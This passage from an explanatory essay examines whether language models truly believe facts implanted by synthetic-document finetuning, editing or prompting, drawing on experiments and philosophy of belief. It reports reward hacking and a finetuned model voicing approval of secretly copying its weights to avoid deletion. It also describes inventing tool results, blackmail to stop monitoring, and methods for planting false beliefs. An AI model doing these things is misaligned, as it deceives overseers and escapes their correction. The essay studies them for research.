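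| Egregious | 9 | Cakes bake at 450°F |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Assad in December 2024 failed |

The facts in the last class do not contradict anything in the model's training text. Slocum and colleagues chose real events that had surprised people, such as the fall of Assad's government in Syria, so the model often rated the false version as more likely even before they altered the model. A high score in that class is therefore weak evidence that a method implants facts well.

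They used three tests of generality. In the first, the model does a practical task in which the fact matters indirectly. The cake model, for example, might write code for a smart oven or build a webpage with a sample recipe. In the second, the model answers a question about a consequence of the fact without being reminded of the fact itself, such as which temperature-related safety rules a commercial bakery should adopt. In the third, it makes a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation of an unknown quantity from a few plausible guesses. The cake model estimates how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Ovens that run hotter should wear out sooner, so reasoning from a baking temperature of 450°F would tend to raise the estimate.

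Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judges whether each answer fits the false version of the facts or the true one. The score is

$$\text{implanted belief rate} = \frac{F}{F+T}$$

where $F$ is the number of answers that fit the false version and $T$ the number that fit the true one. Ambiguous answers drop out. Suppose the cake model writes 40 oven programs, of which 12 heat to 450°F, 8 heat to 350°F and 20 leave the temperature to the user. Its rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, although only 30% of the programs use the implanted figure. So a high rate means that the false fact usually beats the true one when either of them appears, and it leaves open how often that happens.

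The judge's instructions also affect what the scores mean. On practical tasks, the judge must call an answer ambiguous if the model may just be going along with the task's wording. On estimates, the judge must find a specific false claim, such as the 450°F figure, and an unusually large budget isn't enough. The estimate test therefore measures whether the implanted fact appears in the working, which is a weaker requirement than the final number changing in the right direction.

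### What happened with prompts, edits and documents

Prompted models and SDF models applied their implanted facts in all three tests, while AlphaEdit models mostly did not. On practical tasks, prompted and SDF models used the implanted facts at high rates in every class except the egregious one, which includes the cake fact. Some facts also affected answers to distantly related questions. For example, training a model on a false inverse-cube law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

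The SDF training documents were all in English, but the models gave answers that fitted the false facts just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. The rate also did not fall when Slocum and colleagues buried their questions among up to ten distracting clauses. This is evidence against the idea that SDF only trains a stock reply triggered by a keyword.

How well SDF worked depended heavily on how much probability the model already assigned to the false fact. Slocum and colleagues measured this by giving the unaltered model two-choice questions and recording the probability it put on the false option. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most of their measures. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well. The cake fact is hard to implant probably because the unaltered model puts so little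 probability on 450°F.

The published transcripts also compare the three methods on the same requests for another implanted fact, that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that fit Fibonacci ratios. The documents credit this discovery to an invented Dr Elena Marconi. When asked to improve a trading algorithm, the SDF and prompted models both cited Marconi and built the effect into their plans. The AlphaEdit model also used Fibonacci price levels, but only as real market analysts do, alongside moving averages and other standard indicators.

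The models were also asked to estimate the yearly tuition income of graduate courses that combine psychology with quantitative finance in the northeastern United States. The SDF model's answer cited invented brain-scan studies as a source of demand and estimated $66 million. The prompted model's answer also mentioned the invented effect as a reason why universities open such courses, but the effect had no visible influence on its total of $23 million, which was almost the same as the $23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, whose answer never mentioned the effect. The effect's influence on the SDF model's total is unclear, partly because that total included $12.7 million of research income that the question hadn't asked for. These are single transcripts, but they show why a judge that looks for mentions of a fact may overstate the fact's influence on the reasoning.

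Prompting did about as well as SDF on the generality tests. Unlike direct challenges to the fact, these tests therefore don't help to distinguish believing the fact from following an instruction to treat it as true.

SDF models may learn some consequences of a fact directly from the training documents instead of inferring them. For example, if one document is a safety manual for hot bakery kitchens, a model could learn the right answer to the safety question from the manual, without working it out from the baking temperature. Slocum and colleagues point out that the practical tasks look very different from the training documents. This rules out simple copying of a format, but the tasks and documents could still overlap in content.

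Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training texts at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At the low end, all the texts were paraphrases of the original description, and models trained on them did much worse on generality. They conclude that varied documents force the model to connect the fact with the rest of its knowledge. But varied documents are also more likely to cover the topics in the tests, which would explain the result just as well. For Stalnaker, it doesn't matter which explanation is right, since his definition doesn't depend on where dispositions came from. It matters more on Schwitzgebel's account, where a believer should be able to draw new conclusions from the fact when they become relevant.

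### Why an edited statement stays where it is

AlphaEdit did badly even when Slocum and colleagues turned each claim into many differently worded edits, and adding more edits brought no consistent improvement. Part of the difficulty is that an edit can contain too little context or too much. For example, one of their facts reverses the result of a 2022 vote on abortion in Kansas. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short enough to edit cleanly, but it doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it with the other edits about the same vote.

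The arithmetic of the method suggests a deeper reason. When the edited layer receives a key $k$, it returns

$$(W + \Delta P)k = Wk + \Delta P k$$

where $Wk$ is the old value and $\Delta P k$ is what the edit adds. For the key that stands for cake baking, the added part supplies 450°F. A question about servicing bakery ovens produces a different key. AlphaEdit chooses $P$ so that $\Delta P k$ is close to zero for the keys of other stored facts, so in that case the layer returns what it always did. The model learned about oven wear, burns and electricity bills from texts in which cakes bake at 350°F, and the edit leaves all of that alone by design. The feature that protects unrelated facts from damage also prevents related ones from changing.

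An edited fact can still have consequences if the model recalls it while reasoning. If the model writes "cakes bake at 450°F" in its working, the sentence becomes part of the context, and the model can reason from it as it would from a statement in the prompt. But a question about a maintenance budget gives the model little reason to recall baking temperatures.

Even a very restricted change to the weights can implant a fact well if the training behind it covers enough situations, so the size of the change doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Slocum and colleagues carried out SDF with small add-on matrices instead of retraining every weight, and in one experiment they cut these down to rank one, the same simple form as a ROME edit. The result was much weaker than usual after one pass through the documents, but strong after ten. AlphaEdit, by contrast, calculates its change from isolated statements.

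### Models that only pretend

The independent researcher who replicated some of Wang and colleagues' results also found that a model told to pretend could score well on their measures of belief. The researcher trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents in which honey spoils quickly, and compared it with a copy without this training whose system prompt told it to pretend the claim was true. The pretending model scored 100% on all four measures, well above the SDF-trained model. It stayed at or near 100% even when the prompt also included a warning about false finetuning or the truth about honey. Since this model was only following an instruction to pretend, the measures evidently can't distinguish belief from pretence.

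One reply is that a pregnancy test can be a good test even though someone could fool it by adding hormones to the sample. Similarly, a high score may still be good evidence of belief if nobody has asked the model to pretend. The researcher accepted this for models that nobody has tampered with, but worried about using the same measures to develop new implanting methods. Developers who keep whichever methods raise the score could end up training a model to pretend, without being able to tell from the score.

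The researcher then looked for a situation where pretending and believing would lead to different actions. Llama's developers train it to avoid causing harm, so it should drop a pretence that endangers someone. A model that believed the false fact would have no such reason to change its answer. The researcher implanted the claim that bleach is an effective sports drink, then asked questions as a user who was clearly about to drink it undiluted. The pretending model endorsed the plan most often, but only 20% of the time. The researcher's main guess was that 10,000 documents were too few to implant such an outrageous claim. A commenter noticed that the SDF model had also scored poorly on direct questions about bleach, so it had probably never learned the claim properly. The commenter suggested using facts that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination. For example, a tester could implant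 the claim that uranium is lighter than air, then ask whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard.

Slocum and colleagues ran a more successful test of the same idea. They put models in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, and compared SDF models with one that was pretending. The SDF models kept to the false version much more often on subtle facts and on events from before the cutoff. Slocum and colleagues also trained a model to pretend, using conversations that opened with a system prompt that called the facts false and told the model to act as if they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the model went back to the truth. Even after training, pretence seems to depend on the instruction that produced it, while SDF needs no such instruction. This is good evidence that SDF models aren't merely pretending, at least for the more plausible classes of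 facts. The evidence is weaker for egregious facts such as the one about cakes.

### Facts that bear on values

The experiments above tested whether a model uses a false fact in tasks where the fact plainly applies. Other experiments tested whether implanted information changes a model's attitudes and choices more widely, and the effects were much more limited.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, compared two kinds of training. In one, models learned from conversations that expressed liberal or conservative opinions. The resulting shift was weaker on questions further from the training topics, but it still affected the models' behaviour on a separate task that measures gender bias. In the other, models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the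 sentiments they expressed when asked directly about those subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on practical tasks.

Slocum and colleagues found that SDF facts do carry over to tasks, but their study tested something different, so the results may not conflict. A false baking temperature is obviously relevant to a recipe, whatever the model wants. A fact about factory farming changes what someone does only if they care about animals and see that their choice affects some. On Stalnaker's definition, action depends on belief and desire together, so a model could fully believe the documents and act as before because it lacks the relevant aim. It could also have the aim but fail to make the connection, and we can't tell from the factory-farming result which is the case.

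A 2026 experiment on the moral status of AI is more informative because it recorded where behaviour changed and where it did not. An independent researcher trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model on 6,903 documents about an invented 2027 report. In the report, the fictional Machine Cognition Consortium finds that certain advanced language models are moral persons, meaning that the people who use them are obliged to consider their interests. The model scored highly on most of Slocum and colleagues' tests, and prompting with the same information also worked well.

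The researcher next asked the model 50 questions about an imaginary scandal in 2028, in which an AI takes money from its user's bitcoin wallet as payment for degrading work. The model almost never sided with the AI before training, but did so in 38% of its answers afterward. It sided with the AI considerably more often when the information was in its prompt.

Results from longer conversations were mixed. The researcher used Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays out a scenario with the model under test and another scores the transcript. In an interview about AI welfare, the trained model insisted that the Consortium existed, called itself a moral person and, in one run, approved of secretly copying its own weights to another server to avoid deletion. It objected to disabling a shutdown, however, which it described as undermining the operator's control. The trained model behaved much like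 the original in five other scenarios, which put the interests of AIs and humans in conflict in ordinary working situations. In one, the model had to delete another AI that had expressed a wish to continue. In another, it could make unauthorised payments to an AI that complained of unpaid work. In a seventh scenario, which offered it evidence of AIs being mistreated, the trained model began inventing the results of software tools, so the outcome is little evidence of its view of AI welfare.

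The pattern suggests that the model failed to recall the implanted facts. The trained model rarely mentioned the subject unless something in the conversation resembled the documents, such as the year 2027 or the phrase "long-horizon", which the documents use for the AI systems they describe. Many of the belief tests contained that phrase, while the workplace scenarios contained no such cue. Qwen also applied the invented findings to itself, although they concerned eleven specific systems from 2027 and it is an older, smaller model. That looks more like a loose association with AI welfare than careful reasoning from the report. It therefore counts against the alternative explanation that the model believed the report but judged that it gave no reason to disobey instructions at work.

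The experiment had only five runs per scenario, some runs of the original model failed, and there was no prompted model for comparison. The researcher also used far fewer documents than Slocum and colleagues and did not mix in ordinary text. Still, the experiment shows that a model can do well on tests of belief depth and yet behave as it did before in situations where we might expect a human believer to act differently.

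### An implanted belief and later training

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested an implanted belief by measuring its effect on further training. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which models attempt tasks, are scored automatically, and become more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In coding tasks, the score usually comes from running tests on the model's program. The tests may have flaws that a model can learn to exploit, for instance by making the program quit before any test has run. Researchers call this reward hacking.

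Models that learn reward hacking can also start to misbehave in ways unrelated to code, such as deceiving users or cooperating with harmful requests, which is known as emergent misalignment. One likely explanation is that pretraining text links cheating with bad character, so training a model to cheat also strengthens the other traits of that character. A simple remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour mostly doesn't appear.

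Jose and Stastny tested whether a belief implanted beforehand would have the same effect as the prompt. They generated about 56,000 documents, some 200 million tokens in total, set in a world where experts have come to see reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in AI training. One document imitates a 2035 magazine article titled "When We Learned to Love the Hack". They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They used about ten times as much synthetic text as Slocum and colleagues used for a single fact.

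By the usual measures, the trained model adopted the belief. It expressed the new view far more often than the original model on all eleven of Jose and Stastny's tests, most of them adapted from Slocum and colleagues, including when it was challenged. The tests also covered indirect consequences of the view. In one question, a software engineer asked which professional qualifications to get for a career in AI safety. The trained model also rated actual examples of reward hacking more favourably, whether they were its own or supposedly another model's. Jose and Stastny counted more strictly than Slocum and colleagues, keeping ambiguous answers in the total, so the 12 oven programs out of 40 would have scored 30% by their count.

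They then gave the model 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The system prompt described two ways of cheating. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time, with or without the documents. Jose and Stastny measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from conversations run with Petri. The other two were how often the model used blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and how often it framed a human colleague for an offence to expand its own role.

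The model trained on the documents behaved worse than a model that had never seen them. Four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the four highest scores would all come from the runs with documents about 0.8% of the time (1 of 126 possible groupings). The documents therefore didn't work like an inoculation prompt, which should have kept the model well behaved. In the original model, inoculation prompts kept misalignment close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

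Part of the gap existed before reinforcement learning began. Training on the documents alone raised the blackmail score from about 0 to about 0.9, and Jose and Stastny could not explain why. They therefore repeated the comparison without that score.

| Model | Before learning to cheat | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| With the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

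By this measure, learning to cheat increased misalignment about four times as much in the model that had learned to approve of cheating. When Jose and Stastny repaired the flawed tests so that the model couldn't cheat, its misalignment score rose only to 0.334. Most of the increase therefore came from learning to cheat rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

The model with the documents also began cheating sooner, but Jose and Stastny don't think the extra practice explains the difference between the models. Their training method compares several attempts at the same problem and strengthens those that score above the group's average. Once the model cheats successfully on every attempt, all the scores are equal and the weights almost stop changing. Misalignment in these runs levelled off at that point, as expected if this explanation is right.

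On average, the model with the documents spoke more favourably of reward hacking than the original model did under one of the two inoculation prompts. Yet the documents did nothing to stop the damage from learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents may even have strengthened the model's link between reward hacking and misalignment, perhaps by mentioning the two together so often.

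In a second experiment, SDF did influence later training. Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents in which AI systems that cheat on tests also tend to be consequentialist, meaning that they judge acts by their results. The original model didn't strongly associate the two. Its answers to moral questions changed little when it was only trained on the documents or only taught to cheat. When it was trained on the documents and then taught to cheat, it gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF, at the scale they used, can add a new association that steers later learning but can't reliably override an old one.

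The researchers note that they tested only one model and one training environment, and used 200 million tokens, far fewer than the hundreds of billions or trillions used in pretraining. They trained small add-on matrices, and retraining all the weights or using a different set of documents might work better. They also acknowledge that the line between new and old associations is blurry, because the documents that failed were meant to add a new link, between reward hacking and being helpful.

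The content of the documents allows another explanation. In the magazine article, good AI systems look for loopholes and report them to their developers, whereas the models in the experiment learned to exploit loopholes without reporting them. A model could therefore fully accept the article and still treat what it was learning as bad behaviour. However, the model approved of actual examples of silent cheating when asked about them, so if it distinguished between reported and unreported exploits, it didn't apply that distinction in its own judgements.

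### Does later learning belong to the downstream role?

Jose and Stastny call the implanted beliefs shallow because they affect later training unpredictably. Whether this counts against their being beliefs at all depends on whether influencing later learning is part of what a belief does.

People's existing beliefs often affect what they learn from experience. A baker who believes cakes should bake at 450°F and takes a burnt one out of the oven may conclude that the thermostat is faulty, while one who believes they should bake at 350°F would conclude that the oven was too hot. This influence on learning is a downstream effect of the belief about temperature, and it is also part of how the new belief about the thermostat forms. Anyone who defines belief by its downstream role has good reason to include this effect, since drawing conclusions from experience is a kind of inference.

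It is less clear that reinforcement learning works this way. The baker considers the burnt cake and draws a conclusion, but in training an outside procedure adjusts the model's weights according to a score, and the model need not conclude anything about what its cheating means. If a drug altered someone's personality, we wouldn't expect their beliefs about the drug to control the change, so we wouldn't doubt that they held those beliefs if the change didn't match them. On this view, Jose and Stastny measured how two rounds of training interact, which is important for safety but provides little evidence about belief.

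Telling the model in an inoculation prompt that cheating is acceptable changes what it learns from cheating, which fits the comparison with the baker but also has a more mechanical explanation. The prompt is present throughout training, so the model may learn to cheat when such a prompt is there, and much of the effect may stay tied to it. The documents leave no such marker in the context. This could explain the difference between the two methods even if the model believed the documents completely.

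The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about the tests of belief than about belief itself. Two models might both say that cheating is fine, act accordingly in every test and still respond very differently to the same further training. If a downstream-only account of belief covers just present speech and action, the two models count as alike. The account can distinguish them if it also covers dispositions to learn, but its defenders must then explain which kinds of learning count.

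A gentler test would suit the cake model better, because it would teach a fact instead of a habit. Developers could train the model further on documents which say that pies need an oven 50 degrees cooler than cakes do, without giving any temperature, and then ask how hot the oven should be for a pie. An answer of 400°F would mean that the model had combined the new fact with the implanted figure. An answer of 300°F would mean that it was still applying the old figure of 350°F to what it learned, even if it went on recommending 450°F for cakes.

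## The view that a belief must be a stored representation

Suppose the cake model writes 450°F in its recipes, sets smart ovens to 450°F and budgets for the extra wear. A dispositionalist could say, on this basis alone, that the model believes cakes bake at 450°F. On a representational account, this behaviour is only evidence of a belief. The belief itself is a representation inside the model that has the right content and produces the behaviour in the right way.

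### Why dispositions need a cause

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, start from the fact that beliefs cause behaviour. They argue that a disposition to act as if cakes bake at 450°F does nothing until some mental event triggers it, just as a fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. A dispositionalist may reply that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition, but must then say what that is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum doubt that it is a type of brain state, because nobody has found brain areas that correspond to particular beliefs. That leaves mental representations, and a dispositionalist who accepts those as the cause has more or less accepted the view that beliefs are stored representations.

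Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits, which seem to explain behaviour without being stored representations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that traits and beliefs explain behaviour differently. Knowing that Barack Obama is conscientious helps us predict that he won't leave dirty dishes in the sink, but his conscientiousness isn't a separate item in his mind that interacts with other items to cause his behaviour. Beliefs do seem to interact with each other. When a baker infers from the 450°F figure that she should switch the oven on early, one belief causes another.

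Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also draw on psychology experiments. People asked to pick the spades and clubs out of a deck of cards are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although both groups are looking for the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that the second group represents the task in a form that contains negations, and must translate "spade" into that form before acting. A dispositionalist can say that the second group is disposed to sort slowly, but still has to explain where that disposition comes from.

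A language model's dispositions come from its weights. The disagreement is about whether anything in those weights corresponds to a particular belief. SDF might produce the 450°F answers through thousands of unrelated adjustments, some affecting recipes and others affecting oven software, without anything in the model representing the fact itself. Schwitzgebel could still say that this model believes* the fact, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could not.

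Their account also separates storing a belief from gaining access to it. Apollo Research's models, which answered direct questions about a fact but didn't use it in the intended scenario, could be a case of failed access. The model that calculated with an inverse-cube law of gravity but could recognize that law as an error might have stored the false law and the correct one in separate places. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think human memory is fragmented in this way. They cite the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that the nearby railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. Schwitzgebel sees a state between believing and not believing, but they would look for two conflicting beliefs that are active at different times. The distinction between storage and access also matters for unlearning, since a fact may disappear from a model's answers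 but remain in its weights.

A stored representation of "cakes bake at 450°F" could also be part of a doubt or a hope. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that the attitude counts as a belief because of how the mind acquires, stores and changes the representation, and they expect psychology to discover how this happens. Their account therefore includes the upstream role as well as the downstream one.

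### What language models represent

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world. They collect five conditions from philosophical theories of representation. The internal states must carry information about the world, cause what the system does, support sensible reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection. Training arguably meets the last condition, because it repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. For shared structure, they cite an experiment with GPT-3, a model trained only on text. After seeing a few examples that matched shades of red to the numbers computers use for colours, it could also match shades of blue to their numbers.

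Their main example is Othello-GPT, which other researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The model never received the rules or a picture of the board. From its activations alone, a separate program could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. This result alone is weak evidence that the model represents the board, because the activations might contain only a record of the moves, from which the program computed the board. So the researchers altered the activations to change the state of a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. That is good evidence that Othello-GPT was using a representation of the board to predict moves.

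Goldstein and Levinstein place a model's lasting representations in its weights, but researchers mostly study activations, so they have to infer what the weights contain. Researchers also need to leave the fact they are testing out of the prompt, because a model can get a figure such as 450°F from the prompt without having stored it.

None of this shows that models represent anything *as true*. To find a belief, researchers need to find an internal difference between statements a model accepts and those it merely understands.

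### Four requirements

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a representation of this kind: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. They look inside models partly because the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly on them. An experimenter can pay a person for accurate forecasts, but a model has no bank account and may not care about money. (Smolin and Wilder have since obtained fairly consistent answers from models by offering them bets, so this reason is weaker than it was.)

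Accuracy means that the representation should classify most statements correctly in areas where the model ought to know the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein apply this standard to a model's way of representing truth over a suitable set of questions. They allow individual beliefs to be false, so an implanted falsehood does not automatically fail. Requiring every belief to be accurate would make false beliefs impossible. In Davidson's problem of the unknown language, we would begin by assuming that the speaker is right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, then use what we learned to discover her more unusual opinions. Similarly, if an internal signal correctly separates true from false statements about cities and animals, we can use it to find out what the model believes about cakes.

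The standard works only if the falsehoods are exceptions. If developers implanted false facts about everything, nobody could tell which internal signal meant "true". Herrmann and Levinstein consider a different standard, whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its evidence. They reject it for ordinary models because it is harder to test, but suggest in a footnote that it may suit models trained on synthetic data. After reading 40,000 documents in which bakers use 450°F, a model might reasonably believe that figure, although it has also read many recipes that say 350°F.

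Coherence requires the classifications to fit together. If the model represents "cakes bake at 450°F" as true, it should also represent rewordings of that sentence as true and "cakes do not bake at 450°F" as false. If it also represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should do the same for "cakes bake at 450°F and Paris is in France". A fact implanted by ROME is likely to do badly on coherence, because the edit depends on the subject's name and works in only one direction.

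Uniformity means that the same representation of truth should work across subjects. Whatever marks "Paris is in France" as true should also mark the 450°F claim as true. If SDF gave the cake fact its own marker, the model might still answer questions about cakes correctly, but its state would be less like its other beliefs. Models may not have one simple marker for truth. Friedman and Duede describe research that found two directions in a model's activations, one that tracks truth in general and another that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative.

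The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. An experimenter then changes the model's activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using that representation. Likewise, if the cake model uses its representation of the 450°F claim, the same kind of change should alter the temperature in a recipe it writes.

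### How a truth probe works

Researchers usually look for such a representation with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. They collect statements that they know to be true or false, run each one through the model, and record the activations at one layer, often at the last token. A common kind of probe then estimates the probability that a statement is true with the logistic formula

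$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights belonging to the probe, and $b$ is a single number. The product $w \cdot h$ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose there were only two activations, and training had set $w = (1.5, -1)$ and $b = 0$. A statement with activations $(2, 1)$ would give $w \cdot h = 2$ and a probability of 0.88. One with activations $(0, 2)$ would give $-2$ and a probability of 0.12.

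To train the probe, researchers adjust $w$ and $b$ to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \,\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if statement $i$ is true and 0 if it is false, so the sum grows when the probe is confidently wrong. The language model's weights stay fixed, and the probe never receives the text of the statement. After training, $w$ points in the direction that best separates the activations for true statements from those for false ones.

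That direction may represent something other than truth. In most training sets, the true statements are also widely accepted and easy to check online. In an earlier paper, *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann tested a probe that had done well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Later probes have handled negation better, but the general problem is serious for implanted facts. SDF deliberately makes a claim frequent, so a probe that had learned to detect frequent claims would classify it as true whether or not the model believed it.

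### Ordinary probes and adversarial ones

Slocum and colleagues ran two experiments with probes. In the first, they trained probes on layer 35 of each altered copy of Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions unrelated to the implanted facts. They checked that the probes also worked on other sets of simple statements. Then they gave the model two-choice questions about the implanted fact and applied the probe to both answers. They counted a success only if the probe classed the false answer as true and the true answer as false. For the cake fact, it had to accept 450°F and reject 350°F.

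Both SDF and prompting had high success rates for most kinds of fact, but not for the most egregious ones. For the more plausible facts, the implanted version came to resemble the model's true statements, and the original version came to resemble its false ones.

Prompting did surprisingly well, given that Slocum and colleagues also found that prompted models often abandon the fact when someone challenges it. Perhaps such a model takes the fact to be true until someone challenges it. But the probe may also be detecting what is true *according to the text so far*. Herrmann and Levinstein warn about this possibility, because what is true in an imagined world can be as coherent as what is true in the real one.

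In their second experiment, Slocum and colleagues looked for any remaining difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts they had not implanted in the comparison. They trained a probe on layer 15 to separate true from false across 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each topic. They call the probes adversarial because the training data included implanted falsehoods labelled as false. The probes were therefore trained to find a direction that would expose implanted falsehoods in general.

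The adversarial probes detected most of the false facts. But when SDF was used to implant them, the probes missed all the events from after the model's training cutoff and three of the five from before it.

Without the 20 implanted truths as a control, a probe could succeed just by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents or arrived late in training. The implanted truths had the same kind of history, so such a probe would wrongly class them as false. Slocum and colleagues also checked that the probes classed true statements as true on topics left out of the training. When they removed the implanted truths, the probes were better at detecting false events from before the cutoff, but still missed some of these and all the later ones.

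Even with these controls, a difference between implanted falsehoods and truths doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the falsehoods. Someone might remember facts from a sensational newspaper differently from facts learned at school, and believe both. Slocum and colleagues examined one adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features people can often interpret. The probe relied partly on a feature for "normalness". The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and they suspect that the probe relied on this difference. The control might not remove the problem, since there is less reason to present a true fact as surprising.

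The same analysis found that the probe treated resemblance to hypothetical scenarios as a sign of falsehood. This is a bigger problem for the view that the model believes the implanted facts. If the model stores "cakes bake at 450°F" the way it stores "suppose cakes baked at 450°F", then on a representational account its attitude to that content is supposition rather than belief, however well its answers fit the claim.

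The probe for each topic was trained on the other 59, so when an implanted fact escaped detection, it means only that a direction that works on other topics didn't work on that one. Another layer or a more complicated classifier might still reveal a difference. The events from after the cutoff are weak evidence here too, since the false versions were often plausible from the start. The three earlier events are stronger evidence because the model's training text contradicted the false versions. For egregious facts such as the cake one, even the ordinary probes often didn't classify the implanted version as true.

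### Changing the representation to change the answer

A probe reads activations without altering them, so it can't show that the model uses what the probe has found. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements, including use. They trained probes on the activations of whole layers and of single attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer. Large models separated true from false statements well, and pushing their activations along the probe's direction reliably changed their behavior. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found a direction for truth that was consistent across subjects, which answers some of the doubts about uniformity. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism.

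Their results make it more plausible that a model has a general way of representing truth, which developers could use to make the model represent a false claim as true. The results don't show whether SDF does this, but the same steering method could help to find out.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether internal states drive a model's choices when two answers compete. They might tell a model that the capital of France is New York, for example, then ask it for the capital and let it reason before answering. To see which city was present in its activations, they copied an activation into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to write about New York, they counted New York as present in that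 activation. They then averaged over the whole of the reasoning:

$$\mathrm{BD}(g, b) = \frac{1}{|g| \cdot L}\sum_{i}\sum_{\ell} \psi(h_i^{\ell}, b)$$

BD stands for belief dominance, $g$ for the generated text, $|g|$ for its length in tokens, and $L$ for the number of layers. The score $\psi$ is 1 if the answer $b$ can be recovered from the activation $h_i^{\ell}$ at token $i$ and layer $\ell$, and 0 otherwise.

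The measure was the true answer's score minus the false answer's. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the typical difference was 0.45 when the question stood alone and −0.35 after a bare false assertion. It was −0.22 when the prompt attributed the false claim to an anonymous Reddit post and −0.40 when it attributed the claim to *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Llama 3.3 70B changed less, falling from 0.61 to 0.21 after the bare assertion.

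Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then strengthened the representation of the answer the model had not chosen. The balance between the two answers moved in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and the task, compared with 50% expected by chance. Any movement towards the other answer counted as a success, so the effect is weaker than the percentages may suggest. The result is still evidence that these internal states influence the model's answers.

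Whether they are beliefs depends on how "belief" is defined. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use the word for a representation that guides the response, whether or not the model holds it to be true. When they told Gemma to treat the user as absolutely authoritative, New York became even more dominant, which counts as a change of belief on their definition. That definition isn't enough to separate belief from obedience. Their method would still suit the cake model well. An experimenter could strengthen the representation of 350°F while the model writes a recipe and see whether the recipe's oven temperature changes.

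### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance. Accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and build her case on that while privately doubting it. Acceptances guide behaviour, cover many subjects and must be reasonably coherent, so an accepted claim could do well on most of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements.

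Philosophers distinguish acceptance, which depends on what is at stake and can change from one situation to the next, from belief, which responds to evidence but stays much the same across situations. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers have to watch what a model does as the stakes and the evidence change. Slocum and colleagues ran roughly this kind of test when they compared SDF models with a pretending model in situations where a false answer would do harm.

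They also borrow an argument from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields to navigate and detect prey. Researchers had studied how these fish respond to signals that cover a wide area. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that prey produce much narrower signals, and testing those revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed. Probes carry a similar risk, because a probe can only detect what its designer thought to test for. Friedman and Duede point out that researchers probing Othello-GPT got very different results when they labelled squares "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

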